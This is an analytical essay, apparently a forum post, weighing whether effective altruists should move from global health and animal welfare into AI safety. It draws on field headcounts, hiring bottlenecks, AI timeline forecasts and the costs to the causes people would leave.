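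The number of workers is also hard to define, because effective altruists in global health work alongside many people who have never heard of the movement. Suppose the 700 people elsewhere are part of a workforce of 10,000. With equal weights, the first mover would need to be only 3 per cent as productive in AI safety, and moving all 700 would be worth 630 recruits. This is a strong argument for reallocation if effective altruists do the same work as everyone else in those causes, but a much weaker one if they run the unusually effective projects that others neglect, since their departure would then empty a small field. A larger problem should probably also have a larger weight, which would partly offset the effect of the larger count.

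Returns may also fall more slowly than the logarithm implies, especially in a young field. Cotton-Barratt expects his law to fail at the beginning and end of a field, and he cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields but square-root behaviour in new ones. Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) also models progress as speeding up only with the square root of the number of researchers, because they must spend more time catching up as their community advances faster. If √n replaces ln(n) in the worked example and the weights stay equal, moving 200 people is still best, but the move is worth only about 34 recruits, and the first person to move must be 65 per cent as productive.

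Returns may rise at small scales before they fall. Todd described this as an S-curve, in which early hires let an organisation specialise and returns diminish only later. 80,000 Hours thinks rising returns are more likely within organisations than across whole problems. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of 80,000 Hours' method, objects that work on some causes does little good until all the necessary parts are in place, and that a low headcount doesn't show how steeply returns diminish. *Concave and convex altruism* explains that diminishing returns usually favour spreading resources across several options. With rising returns, however, one person moving alone may achieve almost nothing where ten would succeed, so calculating the value of one more worker can give the wrong answer for both the individual and the group.

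Better data could improve all these estimates but would not settle the weights, which involve moral judgements. When 80,000 Hours compares problems by scale, it treats cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.01 per cent as equal to saving 10 million years of healthy life every year. It calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make AI safety four times as important as everything else. Someone who thinks that ratio is ten times too high would use weights of about 0.29 and 0.71, and the model would imply that 14 people should leave AI safety.

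80,000 Hours recommends compromising somewhat when members of a community disagree like this. In its example, a person values one option at 10 and another at 11, while others value the first at 30 and the second at 10. The person should often choose the first, because they give up little and the others gain a lot and become more likely to return the favour. The others may also have noticed something the person missed. So an effective altruist who rates AI safety slightly above global health might still do better to take an excellent job in global health.

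## Can AI safety use more people, and which ones?

How much one more worker adds to AI safety depends on how many people the field already has and which skills they lack. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025, compared with about 400 in his 2022 estimate. About 600 did technical research on problems such as how to read a model's internal workings or how to stop users from getting round its safeguards. The other 500 worked on policy, governance, advocacy and forecasting. His 2022 estimate had 300 in technical research and 100 in the other areas.

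### How good is the count?

McAleese listed 70 technical organisations and 49 others. He looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at the number of full-time workers in each.

The curve that best fits McAleese's numbers for technical work rises by 21 per cent a year. That is probably too low, because he assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened, which inflates the early years and makes later growth look slower. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. The rise from 300 to 600 in three years, or 26 per cent a year, overstates growth because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list left out. This problem is worse for non-technical work, where the count grew fivefold but the fitted curve rises by only about 30 per cent a year, which would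 have little more than doubled it over the same three years.

Several commenters thought the total was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese kept raising his estimates for past years. In 2022 he estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he put that figure at more than 100. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese was still finding people who had worked in the field for years, the current number of technical researchers could be 50 to 100 per cent higher than his count, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that his assumption that staff numbers stayed constant had also raised the early figures. That assumption does not affect the 2025 number, so the commenter's range is probably too high. But McAleese accepts that AI companies may employ many people who work on safety some of the time, and he counted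 only teams that do so full time.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, recommends, among other things, that somebody publish a reliable headcount. If McAleese's fitted rates held, the field would have reached nearly 1,400 FTEs by September 2026.

Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives a partial count. For the column, the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. McAleese's lists have 105 people at the first three companies and nobody at xAI. Most of the difference probably comes from definitions, since Glass.ai included people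 who protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and bug bounty participants. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said Glass.ai's estimates were too low, but none offered a better number.

Any of these counts leaves the field room to grow. McAleese says about 3,000 researchers worked on the Human Genome Project, and thinks a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. His comparisons came from ChatGPT, so they are only a rough guide. A commenter replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. Another estimated that the workforce making AI more capable is growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, faster than the rate McAleese fitted for technical safety.

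### Too few people to supervise the rest

MATS Research runs a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In late 2025 its interviewer, John Teichman, asked 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders which people they needed. He concluded that the main bottleneck for technical organisations is senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers.

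If a senior researcher can supervise four juniors, an organisation with five seniors has room for 20 juniors, however many apply. Hiring a sixth senior makes room for four more juniors, so one experienced hire can add five people in total.

Organisations respond by hiring people who need little supervision and can choose their own research questions and contribute straight away. They have little room for hiring mistakes, so they rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. Teichman found that this counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. It favours insiders and makes it hard for good candidates without connections to get hired. A few large organisations had the capacity to absorb more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

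METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do and what risks they pose, has money but too few people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview, reports that METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and offered salaries of up to $503,000. McAleese had put its staff at 31 a year earlier. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said she would like a team many times larger and could raise the funds for it. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR worries most that the number of people who can evaluate AI systems independently is growing too slowly. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes Barnes as saying that METR and the AI companies' own safety teams feel "woefully under-resourced". She says METR struggles to build tests fast enough and to run all the assessments that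 companies and governments request. METR is only one employer, with high hiring standards, but its experience fits Todd's guess in 2015 that higher salaries would do little to fill such posts.

The field now has a very large number of beginners. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Many programmes also leave places unfilled.

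These numbers are hard to reconcile with the size of the field. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If the same were true of all the 2026 fellows, 1,600 to 2,000 people would enter the field in one year, more than McAleese counted in the entire field in 2025. Either far fewer fellows stay in the field, or some people complete several fellowships, or McAleese's count is much too low. Zurek doubts that more than 80 per cent of fellows stay in the field after the average programme, and gives reasons why the share may be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

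Both sources have limits. Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions, MATS chose the organisations, and few of the interviews were about governance. When a commenter asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up, he said that nobody had formally checked. But MATS trains junior researchers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard they are to place in jobs.

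Zurek had been around AI safety for four months when she published her review, though she got comments from people with more experience. Her acceptance rates come from her own unpublished research. She warns that she relied heavily on a few sources that publish a lot. For the section on grantmaking, these were mainly grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, and for the rest, mainly MATS and its co-director, Ryan Kidd. She also used Teichman's interviews, so her agreement with him about senior researchers is weaker evidence than the same finding from an independent study would be.

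### Researchers and research managers

Newcomers from outside the movement can fill junior research posts, and thousands of them already apply. Someone who left a global health charity to become a junior technical researcher would compete with these applicants and give up years of useful experience. The field would gain little unless they were exceptionally good.

AI safety may still be losing good juniors, because selection is partly luck. Some fellowships get thousands of applications, so reviewers can spend very little time on each. Zurek suggests telling rejected applicants when they met the standard, listing similar programmes in the rejection email, and letting applicants who narrowly missed out go straight to another programme's second round. These changes would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to leave another cause or recruit new people.

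Moving effective altruists into AI safety won't fill many senior research posts, because other cause areas employ few people who have led machine learning research. There are far more candidates outside effective altruism. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had 25,677 authors in 2025, up from 9,617 in 2022, according to Carnegie China data reported in Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. One per cent of them would be about 257 people, or more than 40 per cent of McAleese's technical count. Many of these authors are students or people who have never led a project, and Teichman's interviewees found "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones, especially hard to teach. Even so, recruiting outsiders looks much more promising for senior posts than moving effective altruists. Anthropic now offers established technical leaders a paid research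 placement of six weeks to six months, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

Research managers are also very hard to find, but the job is more open to people from other causes. Zurek points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher. Someone who has run a team of economists at a charity evaluator already knows how to keep projects on schedule, help junior staff improve and notice when a study is failing. They would need to learn enough about AI to follow the work. Nobody has published figures on how often such moves succeed, but even a moderately good manager could free senior researchers to take on more juniors.

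Some safety jobs at AI companies consist of building research ideas into products without making the products worse in other ways. Teichman found that these jobs require senior software engineers, whom companies mostly choose from their own staff. Moving effective altruists into AI safety or recruiting students does little to fill these jobs.

### Security, auditing and policy

Security specialists protect AI systems from theft and attack. Zurek cites a recent analysis in which nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' board required information-security skills, and respondents to a 2023 survey of AI safety experts also often named those skills. The security profession is the obvious place to look for these specialists, since charities that work on malaria or farm animals have few of them. Very few programmes trained people for AI security when Zurek wrote in spring 2026. By November,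 cleverhack listed a new one called M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Zurek was unsure how long the demand would last, because AI systems were getting much better at cybersecurity.

New laws could create a large demand for auditors. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly audits of AI companies' compliance and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk about every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about how companies govern themselves. Finance has many experienced auditors, who could probably learn the governance part sooner than the technical part. For the technical part, auditing firms would compete for the kind of people METR can't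 find. Sara Jacobs, a member of Congress who is working on a federal bill, wants the government to do some of the auditing until independent organisations have enough staff.

Experience from another cause can be valuable in AI policy work. Teichman heard that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, including which agencies exist and how Congress differs from the executive. People learn much of this only by working in or with government. An effective altruist who has spent years lobbying officials in Brussels about farm animals would still have to learn about AI, but already knows how to write a brief, build relationships with opponents and accept a compromise. Political staff from outside the movement also have these skills, and there are many more of them.

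Unpublished data that Zurek saw suggests a shortage of experienced political operators and of people who combine technical and policy knowledge. She is less sure about policy than about any other part of the field, because policy organisations publish almost nothing about their hiring. She found 15 to 20 governance fellowships, which she guesses produce several hundred graduates a year, and at least a few had unfilled places. Some government posts also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, so a good candidate in another country may be ineligible. A commenter on her review objected that most jobs and fellowships are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to people elsewhere are for technical applicants.

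### Operations and field-building

Operations staff handle contracts, pay and recruitment, and run programmes. According to Zurek, organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside AI safety, but they want people who know the field to manage programmes and staff. Senior posts, such as head of operations, are the hardest to fill. Leaving one empty can stop an organisation from growing, so filling it may allow several researchers to join.

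Employers want candidates for these jobs to have both experience and a commitment to the mission. According to Zurek, they mostly find either committed juniors or experienced people who don't share their aims. The case for reallocation is therefore stronger here than for any of the research roles. Someone like the malaria charity's programme manager has run things for years and has already chosen a career for the good it does, though she might not yet care about AI risk in particular and would have much to learn about the field.

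But there are only so many people like her. An employer can also develop whichever of the two qualities someone lacks, by giving a committed junior more responsibility or teaching an experienced outsider about AI. The field has put less effort into either than into training researchers. Zurek heard that many openings for generalists, people with broad organisational skills, attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet expectations. More applications would not solve this. Fellowships usually select for research ability, so generalists often depend on personal contacts and have no way to gain the experience employers ask for.

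Field-building requires still more knowledge of AI safety, because field-builders decide whom to train, where to place them and which organisations to recommend to donors. Zurek argues that there are "close to no pools of candidates" with field-building experience outside the AI safety community, except perhaps people who organise effective altruist groups. She moved from that work into AI safety herself and says the move is difficult even for them. Organisers of university AI safety groups are another possible source, but most want to become researchers.

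Two commenters disputed her claim about outside candidates. She told the first that many people do have such experience, but they don't gather where employers could easily find them, and their job titles rarely mention field-building. The second was unconvinced. The environmental movement has decades of experience, and the Sierra Club alone has about 4 million members and chapters in every American state. Labour, religious, health and voter-registration movements have organisers too, and the commenter estimated that tens of thousands of people across such movements do this work. They have networks, and many are on LinkedIn. The commenter added that if AI safety organisations prefer people they already know, they should say so and stop claiming that nobody else exists.

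The commenters are right that the people exist, but whether they are suitable depends on the job. A union organiser knows how to start a local group, keep volunteers and turn them into leaders, and probably does it better than most people in AI safety, but would at first struggle to advise a donor on which interpretability project to fund. Zurek credits a six-month fellowship with giving her the contacts and knowledge to make her own switch, which suggests that someone with the right background could learn the essentials in months. Offering a similar fellowship to experienced organisers from other movements would directly test her claim.

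### Grantmakers and founders

Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hazell says they are so short of time that they often pass over promising opportunities, and new money will add to their work. Some teams have grown quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. Zurek suspects that growing much faster would make their decisions worse.

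People disagree about how much experience grantmaking requires. 80,000 Hours recommends becoming very good in a field before making grants in it. But Hazell joined Coefficient Giving straight from graduate school, and Jake Mendel, who works there, writes that even junior grantmakers can help develop its strategy for technical AI safety. Critics worry that people who fund political advocacy have rarely worked in it themselves.

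A grantmaker who spoke to Zurek defended hiring young people, arguing that senior people in AI safety have other important work to do and that experienced outsiders often lack the necessary values or initiative. The grantmaker also thought advocacy experience was less useful than it sounds, because even advocates seldom find out which of their actions worked. Zurek notes that this person had entered grantmaking early, and so had some reason to defend the practice.

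The objection to outsiders applies less to effective altruists who already make grants in global health or animal welfare. They have shown the right values and have practice at spotting weak proposals. If a new graduate can learn the AI part on the job, an experienced grantmaker from another cause probably can too. Conrad's point about comparative advantage still holds, but AI safety has so few grantmakers that even five or ten people switching would make a noticeable difference.

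The evidence is weakest for founders and leaders. Zurek suspects a shortage because senior people are scarce everywhere else in the field, and she has heard of a few organisations that struggled for a long time to hire a leader. In a 2024 survey for the Meta Coordination Forum, respondents expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit for, but they were answering for effective altruism as a whole. A shortage would also be easy to miss, because when a leader leaves, a researcher may take over out of duty, and the post then looks filled from outside.

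People who have built charities in other causes have useful experience for these roles, and so do entrepreneurs from outside the movement. Both are at a disadvantage because funders and incubators look for credibility in AI safety, which people usually earn through research. Zurek found no incubator that reported a shortage of promising founders. She thinks the field could use more founders, but she also thinks there may be enough already and that they lack support.

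### Will AI systems do the work instead?

An effective altruist might find after a year of retraining that an AI system can do the job. This is a serious possibility for junior technical work, where organisations told MATS Research that they expected to need fewer people within two to five years.

Teichman also found that experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than beginners. They can see when AI-written code is badly designed and tell the AI what to fix, while juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. So AI may raise the standard that human applicants must meet. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly says in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and that Claude now does much of that work. He says Anthropic is hiring more people with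 long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

MATS calls researchers who carry out experiments on an existing programme "Iterators", and those who create new lines of research "Connectors". Employers have mostly wanted Iterators. That is beginning to change, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Kidd, partly because coding agents let people do AI research with less engineering skill. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. A good economist or biologist moving from another cause may no longer have to spend years learning to program, but will have to judge which AI experiments are worth running, which few people new to a field can do.

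Recent tests suggest that AI systems are much better at carrying out research than at judging it. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In the same month, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which models choose the better of two safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with so few pairs, luck alone typically shifts a score by about five points. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

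METR found a similar gap when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, assessed how well public models do work that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason for the gap is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. This is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

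These results are for models from the second half of 2026, and the gap could close. While the gap lasts, automation makes the shortage of supervisors worse, because senior researchers now have AI agents to direct as well as junior staff. It also gives organisations a reason to hire fewer juniors. If they do, fewer people will grow into senior roles within the field, and it will depend even more on recruiting people who gained their experience elsewhere.

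## Do short AI timelines favour moving people now?

If people have only a few years to affect how AI turns out, someone who can start useful work soon is worth more than someone the field must first find and train. MacAskill gave this as a reason for moving effective altruists into AI safety. The strength of this reason depends on how long each person takes to become useful and how much good they would have done in their old job.

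### What a delay costs

With T years left, someone who needs d years of preparation does T − d years of useful work, or none if d is longer than T. Suppose, for illustration, that an effective altruist from another cause needs one year to retrain and a newcomer needs three, including the time it takes to find them and interest them in the problem.

| Years left | Mover's useful years | Recruit's useful years | Recruit's value relative to the mover's |
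|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| 20 | 19 | 17 | 89% |

The mover is two years ahead in every row. That lead is half of the mover's useful time if five years are left, but only about a tenth if 20 years are left.

People from other causes have this advantage only if they become productive quickly, and not all of them do. An economist at a charity evaluator who wanted to do machine learning research might also need three years, which would remove the mover's advantage at every horizon. A security specialist at a bank might need only six months, and would then work for four and a half of the five years. Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* groups major career changes with movement-building and training students, as work that can be very valuable but only after several years.

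If Rodriguez is right that the point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months, someone who needs a year to retrain may have six months or less to be useful. Her appeal therefore makes most sense for people whose skills carry over almost immediately, such as experienced operations staff.

It is also unclear when the useful years end. *Timelines to what?* proposes counting to the period when people make the most important decisions about AI, rather than to a single deadline. A technical researcher may have little to add once AI systems do research better than people. Someone who works on regulation could miss their main opportunity years before that, or still have plenty to do afterwards.

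Some years of work are also worth more than others. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an older essay by Ord, discusses several reasons for this. People see a threat more clearly as it approaches, so they can aim their work better later, but early work can set a field's direction and help it grow. If the last two of the five years counted double, the mover's total would be 6 and the recruit's 4, so the recruit would be worth two thirds as much as the mover instead of half.

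### Counting what the old cause loses

The table leaves out the work that the mover gives up. Let c be the value of a year in the old job as a fraction of a year in AI safety. The mover gives up all T years, including the year of retraining, so the move is worth (T − 1) − cT. The recruit is worth T − 3, if their previous work counts for nothing. Moving someone is better when

(T − 1) − cT > T − 3

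which simplifies to T < 2/c.

In the earlier example of a movement with 1,000 people, c for the first mover was 0.43 when AI safety and the other causes had equal weights, so moving beats recruiting only if fewer than about 4.7 years are left. When AI safety had a weight of 0.8, c was 0.11, which raises that limit to about 19 years. With equal weights, even a five-year timeline slightly favours recruiting, because the mover's net contribution is 1.9 years and the recruit's is 2. As more people move, c rises and the limit falls.

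People who think AI makes other causes pointless are in effect setting c to zero. If they are right, moving someone who retrains faster than a new recruit is the better choice, however long the timeline.

### Does AI make other causes pointless?

In July 2025, Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, examined three arguments that AI makes work on other causes useless or nearly useless.

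**Aligned AI will solve the other problems.** On this argument, aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, will soon eradicate malaria and end factory farming, so people should not spend the next few years on either. That follows only if a lack of intelligence is the obstacle to solving these problems, and if the people whose wishes the AI follows want them solved.

Clatterbuck and her co-author doubt both. An AI system might invent cheap cultured meat, but companies would still have to build the factories, governments would have to permit the product and customers would have to want it. Meat producers will use AI too, perhaps to make factory farming larger and more profitable, and an AI that follows most people's present preferences would have no reason to stop them. Malaria looks easier, because nobody has a commercial interest in making it worse. Even so, the lives saved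 over five years still matter. A commenter added that insecticide-treated bed nets last only about three years, so AI hardly affects the case for buying them unless it transforms health care within about four years.

One reader thought the authors were too pessimistic about meat. The reader argued that AI could skip years of trial and error, and that investors much richer than today's could pay for many factories at once, so the change might take only a couple of years. One of the authors conceded that building capacity was a weak part of the argument, and instead argued from social and legal resistance.

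Forecasts for infectious disease only partly support the optimistic argument. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts predicted 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. About 2.5 million people died of these diseases in 2023. If annual deaths fell in a straight line to 500,000 in 2050, roughly 30 million people would still die between 2027 and 2050. Rapid AI progress would help a great deal, but health charities would still have much to do in the meantime.

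If AI is about to kill everyone, preventing that is the best thing anyone can do for poor people or for animals. But anyone who concludes that misaligned AI makes other work nearly worthless has to think that catastrophe is very likely and would leave nobody alive to benefit.

The authors compare this with nuclear war, which could also wipe out the gains from most other work but has never persuaded people to drop everything else. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons. This difference is a good reason to put more people on AI, but a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe reduces the expected value of other work by at most about a tenth. Some bad outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship or far more factory farming, would also leave people and animals alive, and work on other causes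 could make those outcomes less likely.

Work that pays off quickly keeps much of its value even if the world will end soon. A commenter on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* estimated that a charity promoting the stunning of shrimp before slaughter would be half as cost-effective if the world were certain to end in ten years. The commenter still thought the charity would do far more good per dollar than the best work in AI safety, but that comparison depends on a very high estimate of how much shrimp suffer.

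**People in other causes should wait.** AI may change the world so much that today's plans stop making sense, so people in other causes should save their resources and plan again afterwards. This argument holds only if current knowledge will go out of date and a cause can stop work without losing much.

Clatterbuck and her co-author reply that some knowledge, such as whether chickens can suffer, will last. If someone has no idea whether AI will help or hinder a project, the possibilities may cancel out and leave the current plan the best available. A cause that stops work also loses the experts who could advise on what to do once AI arrives. The same uncertainty affects AI safety projects, many of which depend on today's companies, laws and technology. Even if the argument succeeded, it would support saving money and learning new skills rather than moving to AI safety.

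All three arguments treat AI's arrival as a single event that decides everything, but the authors expect a series of changes spread over time and across countries. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1951 that nuclear weapons would probably, before the century ended, bring human extinction, a return to barbarism or a world government. They also point out that other causes can help the transition to AI go well. Animal advocates can influence the values that AI systems learn, and the networks that countries build to detect pandemics could help them cooperate in an AI emergency.

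### A weaker claim is enough

The best replies from people who favour moving hold even if other work still has value. One commenter suggested that AI might cut the expected value of other causes by 50 to 90 per cent. With equal weights, a 50 per cent cut lowers c from 0.43 to 0.21, and moving people beats recruiting at any horizon up to about nine years. A 90 per cent cut raises that limit to about 47 years.

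The authors agreed that AI could reduce the value of many projects but rejected a standard discount, because AI makes some projects more valuable. For example, making it harder to buy ingredients for biological weapons matters more once AI can supply the knowledge that would-be attackers now lack. This is a good reason to judge projects one by one, but it doesn't show that the average discount is small.

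Another commenter objected more simply that the main case for working on AI was always that AI matters more, and that other causes can keep all their value and still matter less. The authors had said they doubted that the claim that AI matters more holds generally, but otherwise set the question aside. A third commenter worried that people would ask whether their current work is still useful instead of whether they could do much more good elsewhere.

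These replies rightly shift the argument back to c. Clatterbuck and her co-author argue convincingly that c is above zero for most causes. But someone can accept everything they say and still put c at 0.1, because they think a year of AI safety work does ten times as much good.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The biggest recent change followed METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which ended in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR was very unsure of the size of the effect and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Outsiders can't fully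 check the estimate because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. In April, however, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

Within a week of METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume no large deliberate slowdown in development. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

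The group has changed its mind before. Its members published the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025, then moved to a later estimate for the likely arrival of AGI, between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. The large change came less than three months later, and a career change can easily take longer than that.

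Larger panels expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected it in 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report.

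These dates are probably too late, because similar groups have recently underestimated AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and experts had underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. But Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic growth or employment so far. AI doing nearly every office job is closer to that kind of change than to proving a theorem, so the panel's error on AGI may be smaller than its error on mathematics.

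Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.

### What the forecasts imply for the choice

Ord's median date is 11 years after the start of 2027, which gives the mover 10 years of work and the recruit 8. The superforecasters' median is 20 years after that point, as in the last row of the table. On either date, someone who gives the causes equal weight should prefer recruits. Someone who gives AI safety a weight of 0.8 should prefer movers on Ord's date and would find the two options almost equal on the superforecasters' date.

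If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, neither effective altruists who switch to AI safety nor new recruits will finish preparing in time to do much technical research. The shortest forecasts therefore favour people who are ready today, many of whom work outside the movement. They give little reason for hundreds of people from other causes to spend 2027 retraining as researchers.

Planning for a single date is a mistake. If AI is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or in 20, the mover gets 10 useful years on average and the recruit gets 8.5. But work may matter more if AI arrives soon, because so few people will have prepared for it. If each year of work counts ten times as much in the two-year case, the mover's average rises to 14.5 and the recruit's stays at 8.5, so the recruit's value falls from 85 per cent of the mover's to 59 per cent.

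Ord favours some hedging of this kind for society as a whole, but he suspects that people already working on AI have gone further and are betting on an early arrival. Slow projects can grow enormously if there is time. Giving What We Can, for example, has gained more than 10,000 members since 2009. Recruiting students has the same appeal if timelines are long, but *Does most of your impact come from what you do soon?* points out that it makes less sense if they are short.

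For an individual, the consequences of guessing wrong can be serious. A first-year student who commented on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25 per cent. The student thought that rushing through a degree to get into AI safety would be right if transformative AI came within five years, but would otherwise leave them with shallow skills. They proposed to keep studying and switch only on a clear signal, such as conservative superforecasters predicting AGI before 2040. The superforecasters' median forecast in May was still seven years later than that. If the signal comes, the student will have much less time to retrain than they have today.

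## What is lost when people leave other causes?

When someone leaves a cause for AI safety, the loss to that cause depends partly on what they were getting done and whether anyone could take over from them. A headcount shows how small the cause is, but it doesn't show either of these things.

### Work left undone

Farm animal welfare has few people to spare. Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* covers 211 organisations in 50 countries, which together spend $259.6 million a year. Nearly two thirds of them have fewer than ten full-time staff, according to Faunalytics' *Mapping Global Animal Advocacy Spending*. Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on farm animals, estimated in December 2025 that the whole movement had a few thousand full-time advocates.

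Farm animal advocates' best-known campaign presses food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. In mid-2025 Bollard estimated that fewer than a thousand full-time advocates had spared over 300 million hens from cages in about a decade. That is more than 300,000 hens per advocate, or about 30,000 a year.

This figure is an average, but someone thinking of leaving needs the marginal figure. If returns are logarithmic, starting from a field of one person, the thousandth advocate adds about a seventh of the average, or 4,300 hens a year. Even that estimate assumes that none of these hens would have been cage-free without the campaigns, and cage-free hens still live on commercial farms.

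The campaigns also need people to defend their gains. Most companies promised to go cage-free by 2025, but Walmart, Kroger and Target had all backtracked by the middle of that year, and Arizona had delayed its ban on caged eggs by seven years. The cage-free share of American hens still rose from 39 to about 46 per cent during 2025. Bird flu may explain part of the rise, because it had cut the supply of caged eggs more than the supply of cage-free eggs. If campaigners leave now, more companies may decide that nobody will hold them to their promises.

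In global health, losing a researcher does more harm than it did a year ago. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Most of the new money comes from Coefficient Giving, which raised its 2026 commitment from $175 million to $1 billion. With the same staff, each researcher would be responsible for more than twice as much money as before. One of GiveWell's two main goals for the year is to expand its research capacity, which would be harder if experienced researchers left.

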